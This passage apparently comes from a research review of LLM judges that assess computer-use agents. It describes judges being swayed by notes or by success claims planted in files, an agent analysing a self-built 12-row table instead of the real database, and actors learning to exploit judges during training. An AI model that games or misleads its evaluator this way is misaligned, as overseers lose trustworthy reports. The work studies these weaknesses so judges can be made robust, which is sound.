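The last column is higher than the one before it because a note that contradicts a wrong verdict sometimes leads the judge to correct it. Opus was the most accurate judge without a note but the least accurate when the notes targeted its correct verdicts.

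Brown and colleagues report that judges reversed up to 40% of correct verdicts, but some individual results in their paper are higher. Qwen3-235B reversed 36 of its 47 correct verdicts (77%) on database tasks. At the other extreme, Sonnet reversed 3% on SWE-Bench Verified. On average, judges reversed 11% of correct verdicts even after a remark from someone who claimed only to have skimmed the run and thought it might be incomplete.

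The judges usually kept using their tools. In one task, the actor had to add 200 customer records to a database. The judge with the note counted the rows, spot-checked several, and wrote that the evidence strongly indicated success, but failed the run in deference to the expert. Three annotators classified 97 reversals of the verdict on whether the task had succeeded. In 73% of them, the judge had reached the right conclusion and then abandoned it. In 18% it had searched less thoroughly, and in 9% it had invented a fact or a requirement.

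A judge that searches less thoroughly can produce a false positive. One agent had to analyse a company database with about 300,000 employees, but built its own table of 12 people and analysed that instead. Without a note, the judge made 30 tool calls, queried the original tables and scored the work 25 out of 100 for completeness. When given a note that the work was complete, the judge stopped after 11 calls and scored it 95.

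The two Claude judges reversed more verdicts when they took more turns, while the other two reversed fewer. The study didn't control the number of turns, so difficult runs may have caused both the longer investigations and the reversals.

The wording of the note also affects the judge. In a separate test, Sonnet had to identify which errors from a fixed list were present in a failed run. Given a note stating that the run contained all of them, Sonnet marked 65% of the errors it had previously left unmarked. Given a note with a request to verify the same errors, it marked 22%. A system that passes one judge's opinion to another can therefore reduce the effect by phrasing the opinion as a question.

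Brown and colleagues also tested four remedies with Sonnet as the judge.

| Remedy | Correct verdicts overturned | Wrong verdicts corrected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% |
| One line telling the judge not to defer to any stated verdict | 5% | 12% |
| A page of advice drawn from the judge's past runs | 8% | 13% |
| A requirement to cite evidence for every criterion | 16% | 19% |
| A second pass that reviews each verdict of failure | 16% | 29% |

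Suppose a judge would get 750 of 1,000 runs right, and a note contradicts every verdict. Without a remedy, the judge changes 135 correct verdicts to wrong ones and 75 wrong verdicts to correct ones, a net loss of 60 correct verdicts. With the one-line warning, those numbers fall to about 38 and 30, a net loss of about eight. The warning is the better choice here even though it prevents many corrections. But the researchers wrote it knowing what kind of note the judge would receive, so it may work less well against other kinds.

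Brown and colleagues argue against hiding earlier opinions altogether, because about a third of the corrections came from a better investigation. In one search task, the actor claimed a film was on a director's list of favourites, but the site blocked the judge from opening it. The judge assumed the claim was true when it had no note, but after reading a note that predicted failure, it fetched an archived copy of the list and found that the film wasn't there. A system could try to keep this benefit by letting the judge rule first and then asking it to investigate the opposing view, although they didn't test that order.

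### Evidence within reach

The archived list was available to both judges, but only one looked for it. Wang and colleagues studied this kind of failure in their 33 desktop runs, chosen because the recording lacked the deciding evidence and the interface could still supply it. They counted three kinds of wasted effort by the Probe: aimless scrolling and waiting, repeated actions, and dead-end actions. Aimless scrolling and waiting was about two thirds lower with the trained judge's checks, and the other two are shown below.

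| Share of the Probe's actions | Checks by prompted GPT-5.4 | Checks by the trained judge |
|---|---|---|
| Sought relevant evidence | 47.6% | 61.9% |
| Returned to something already inspected | 19.8% | 13.6% |
| Led to a dead end | 25.4% | 21.7% |

The categories overlap, so the columns need not add up to 100%. Training reduced dead ends the least. Even with better checks, more than a fifth of the actions were dead ends, although the evidence was accessible in every case. The figures cover only actions, so they don't measure how often a dead end caused a wrong verdict. If the judge is still uncertain after its second call to the Probe, the actor gets no reward, so a successful run counts as a failure.

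Some of the repetition may occur because the Probe keeps no record between calls and can return to a menu it has already searched. Keeping a short list of the places it has visited would be a simple fix.

A judge can also go wrong by asking a capable Probe to look for something that never existed. Cui and colleagues say ProRe's reasoner invents probing tasks, and they give this as one reason ProRe scored lower than their own judge, VAGEN. They are describing a competitor, and they don't report how many tasks were invented.

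Cui and colleagues expect fewer inventions on phones, where the environment is simpler. Their results are consistent with the charge, since VAGEN's lead over ProRe in agreement with the scripts was smaller on phones than on desktops. With UI-TARS-1.5-7B as the actor, the lead was 1.7 points on phones and 3.8 on desktops. But they also blame the loss of information between ProRe's two models, and the two causes can't be separated using these scores. The remedy, which Sun and colleagues also use, is to inspect the applications before writing the checks.

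### Failing a correct run

A judge that finds no evidence of an action may wrongly conclude that the actor did nothing. It may also read too much into an instruction and fail a run over a condition the user never set. *SCOUT* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) sets out detailed rules against both errors for a judge that decides whether an actor completed a desktop task and, separately, whether it did anything harmful.

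A single model call, without tools, lists the points to check for completion. The model sees the instruction and a screenshot taken before the run, and may include a point only if the instruction sets an objective test for it. For example, "clean up" doesn't mean a folder must be empty. An instruction to copy files into a folder requires every file to arrive, but doesn't forbid other files there. A vague phrase doesn't cancel a precise one beside it, so "rename A to B and handle any permission issues" still produces a check for the new name.

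In a second call, the judge inspects the machine. The prompt instructs the judge not to fail a run merely because it looked in the wrong place, saw an error message partway through, or didn't see the actor do the work. If a command finds nothing, the judge should open the last few screenshots, since a completed form may exist only on the screen. But the same prompt also instructs the judge to be extremely cautious before giving a verdict of success, which favors a verdict of failure.

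The judge's F1 for completion was 74.5 on AutoElicit-Bench, a set of safety tests based on OSWorld, compared with 68.7 for VAGEN and 68.6 for the Interactive Reward Agent. With Kimi K2.5 as the actor, VAGEN scored higher, with 79.7 against the judge's 76.7. Each judge evaluated a separate set of new runs, and the researchers' tests of individual components measured only the safety verdicts, so the scores don't show how many wrongful failures the rules prevent.

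A judge that is barred from adding unstated conditions can also excuse real mistakes. The instruction "buy this book" doesn't explicitly forbid a second order. Sun and colleagues would require exactly one new order, which is closer to what most customers mean. Chen and colleagues' safety checks, which cover changes well beyond the request, could still catch the duplicate, but a system that used only the completion verdict would miss it.

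### Credit for something the actor did not do

The prompt in *SCOUT* also says that a run succeeds if the final state meets the requirement, "regardless of how it got there or who did it". The case for this rule is that a user who asks for a setting to be on usually doesn't care which menu the actor used, and that the judge often can't prove who made a change. If it demanded proof, it would fail correct runs with incomplete recordings. Many benchmark scripts also inspect the result and ignore the method.

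The case against checking only the final state is strongest in training. Suppose the account already contains an order for the book, and an actor attempts the purchase eight times from that starting point. An attempt that does nothing passes, while one that opens the order page and accidentally cancels the old order fails, so training favours doing nothing. If all eight attempts pass, the actor learns nothing from comparing them.

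A judge can wrongly credit the agent with an order that someone else placed. A record of the account from before the run lets the judge identify earlier orders, but not orders that another person placed during the run. On a reset test machine, there are few other ways an order could appear. In a shared household account, another person might buy the book the agent was asked to buy while the agent is stuck on the payment page. To rule this out, the judge has to compare the order's time and details with the agent's steps.

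Chen and colleagues judge safety by a different standard, which requires the judge to assess the action itself. If an actor deletes an original file, the run is unsafe even if a file with the same name later reappears. In one case, the user asked for a particular access setting on the files in a folder tree and "any related parent directories". The three files in the folder had the right setting, so the run passed for completion. But the actor had also changed files throughout the user's home directory, including stored keys and programs, so the run failed for safety. A reward based on completion alone would have reinforced that behaviour.

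Chen and colleagues reviewed the cases of system sabotage that this judge missed and found that it tended to rely on visible results without examining what the actor was trying to do.

The two standards can coexist if the judge answers separately whether the outcome exists and whether the actor produced it. A customer who only needs the book can rely on the first answer. A training system needs both answers and can leave out runs where the second is unclear.

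### Checking at the wrong moment

In another of Chen and colleagues' cases, the user asked the actor only to add recipients to an email, but the actor clicked Send. When the judge opened the live screen, it found a "Sending" dialog. If the judge had looked a few seconds later, the dialog might have disappeared, and it would have had to check the Sent folder instead.

The book purchase, which Cui and colleagues use to illustrate how easy checking can be, has the same problem. The check assumes that the order page is up to date. If the page lags behind the purchase, the judge may fail a correct run. If the shop cancels the order before the check, the judge may find no order and conclude that the actor never placed one.

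| Response | If the order page lags | If the shop cancels the order | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait, then check once | The judge finds the order if the wait is long enough | The judge can see a cancellation during the wait, but not a later one | Every run waits |
| Check at once and repeat if the order is missing | The judge finds the order on a later attempt | The judge misses a cancellation after it has seen the order | Only runs without a visible order wait |
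| Abstain if the recording shows a confirmation but the page shows no order | The judge avoids a wrongful failure | The judge leaves the result open | The run has no verdict |

Suppose orders take an average of 20 seconds to appear, and the delays follow an exponential distribution. The chance that a real order is still missing after t seconds is e^(−t/20), which is 37% after 20 seconds, 5% after a minute and 0.2% after two minutes.

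The time between checks therefore matters more than the number of checks. If the judge checks immediately and again five seconds later, the second check still misses the order 78% of the time. Sun and colleagues require two separate refutations, but that wouldn't prevent this error if both checks read the same outdated page. The judge would need to wait longer between checks or use an independent source, such as the shop's confirmation email.

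Waiting one extra minute for each of the 96,000 verdicts in one pass of Cui and colleagues' training would add 1,600 machine-hours. Repeating the check only when the order is missing saves little time with an actor that usually fails. If 22.4% of the runs succeed, at least 77.6% have no order to find, and waiting a minute for each of those still takes about 1,240 hours. The saving is much larger with an actor that usually succeeds.

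A judge's abstention helps only if the system treats it as missing information. Sun and colleagues count abstentions as failures when they need a yes-or-no score, so a delayed order would still lower the actor's score.

No waiting time can rule out a cancellation, because a shop can cancel an order days later, so the verdict should record when the judge looked. If the page lists the order as cancelled, the judge can also note separately that the actor placed the order and that the customer won't get the book. Whether the actor deserves a reward then depends on whether it could have prevented the cancellation, for example by choosing a copy that was in stock.

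### Text that influences the judge

A judge reads pages, files and messages to find facts, but these can also contain claims about whether the task succeeded, and the agent being judged may have written some of those claims. For example, a notes file that says "order placed successfully" doesn't prove that an order exists.

Brown and colleagues measured how much the position of such a claim matters, again by counting the errors that Sonnet newly marked in failed runs. Their strongest note led the judge to mark 77% of the remaining errors when placed in the judge's instructions, and 43% when placed at the end of the recording as a message from the actor. Spreading 25 such messages through the recording had about the same effect as one. Judges thus gave less weight to text in the recording than to their instructions, but it still influenced them. The note claimed that the run contained errors,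 so the experiment doesn't measure how well an actor could persuade a judge to pass a failed run.

Cui and colleagues found a smaller effect from the actor's ordinary commentary. FullTrajEval, which receives the actor's text, disagreed with the human labels about five more times than the screenshot-only ZeroGUI on the weaker actor's runs, and about four fewer times on the stronger actor's. Differences this small are weak evidence that the text harms or helps.

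Chen and colleagues remove the actor's reasoning before their judge reads the list of actions. This keeps out the actor's direct claims of success, but not text the actor typed into a document or form. Separating attested from asserted evidence leaves the same gap, because reading a file counts as an observation even if the actor wrote the file.

A better protection is to base each check on a record that the actor can't write freely, such as the shop's own order number and time. Checks that have an exact answer can be settled by ordinary code, as in Sauron, because code can't be persuaded. When a model has to interpret the content, its instructions should tell it to treat statements in a page or file as material to examine, not as directions to follow.

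### Errors that the actor and judge share

Reopening a page doesn't help if the judge misreads it the same way the actor did. Suppose both use a model that takes "library binding" to mean a used library copy. The actor rejects the right book, and the judge reads the same label and approves the rejection.

Cui and colleagues' desktop results allow a rough test of whether a judge misses more failures when the actor is the same model, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged both its own runs and those of UI-TARS-1.5-7B. Of the runs that humans had labeled as failures, VAGEN passed about 15 of 125 by Claude (12%) and about 12 of 256 by UI-TARS (5%). Errors shared by the judge and the actor could explain the difference. But Claude was also the stronger actor, and its failures may have come closer to success and been harder to detect. Separating these explanations would require a judge from another model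 family to rule on the same runs.

Brown and colleagues' data contain a different sign that the relationship between judge and agent matters. Sonnet 4.6 produced all the SWE-Bench Verified and Terminal-Bench runs that the judges assessed. When Sonnet judged those runs and a note contradicted its verdict, it changed only 5% of its correct verdicts and 6% of its wrong ones. On the AJ-Bench runs, which came from various models, it changed 21% of its correct verdicts and 71% of its wrong ones.

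The researchers consider Sonnet's low rate of harmful changes on its own runs consistent with a preference for its own work. The tasks also differed, which may explain part of the gap. Without a note, Sonnet judged 76% of its own runs correctly, the same share as Opus. Judging its own work therefore didn't visibly lower Sonnet's accuracy, although Opus belongs to the same model family and may share some of its errors.

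A majority vote among several judge models can make the result worse if some of them are weak. When Brown and colleagues had three models classify the 97 reversals, Opus alone agreed with the human majority on 77.3%, while the vote of all three agreed on 74.2%. The other two models outvoted Opus in nine cases, and Opus had been right in six of them. A stronger judge from a different family, with people reviewing a sample of its verdicts, may be more useful than a larger panel.

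During training, the actor can also learn behaviour that the judge rewards even when the task isn't done. The clearest sign of this would be the judge passing a growing share of runs while the success rate measured by the scripts stays the same. Wang and colleagues report 81.4% agreement for the actor's training, but this is an average, so it can't show whether false positives became more common as the actor changed.

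In both their experiment and that of Cui and colleagues, the actor's success rate, as measured by the benchmark scripts, rose after training, so the actors had learned more than how to satisfy the judge. They may still have exploited the judge on particular tasks, especially those where it relied on the recording alone.

Brown and colleagues cite *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper on rewards for coding agents, for the finding that judges built to use tools become less robust as training optimises an actor against them. Web and desktop tasks differ from coding tasks, so the effect may be larger or smaller there. Developers can test for this decline by saving the actor at several points in training and having people inspect a random sample of the runs that the judge passed at each point.
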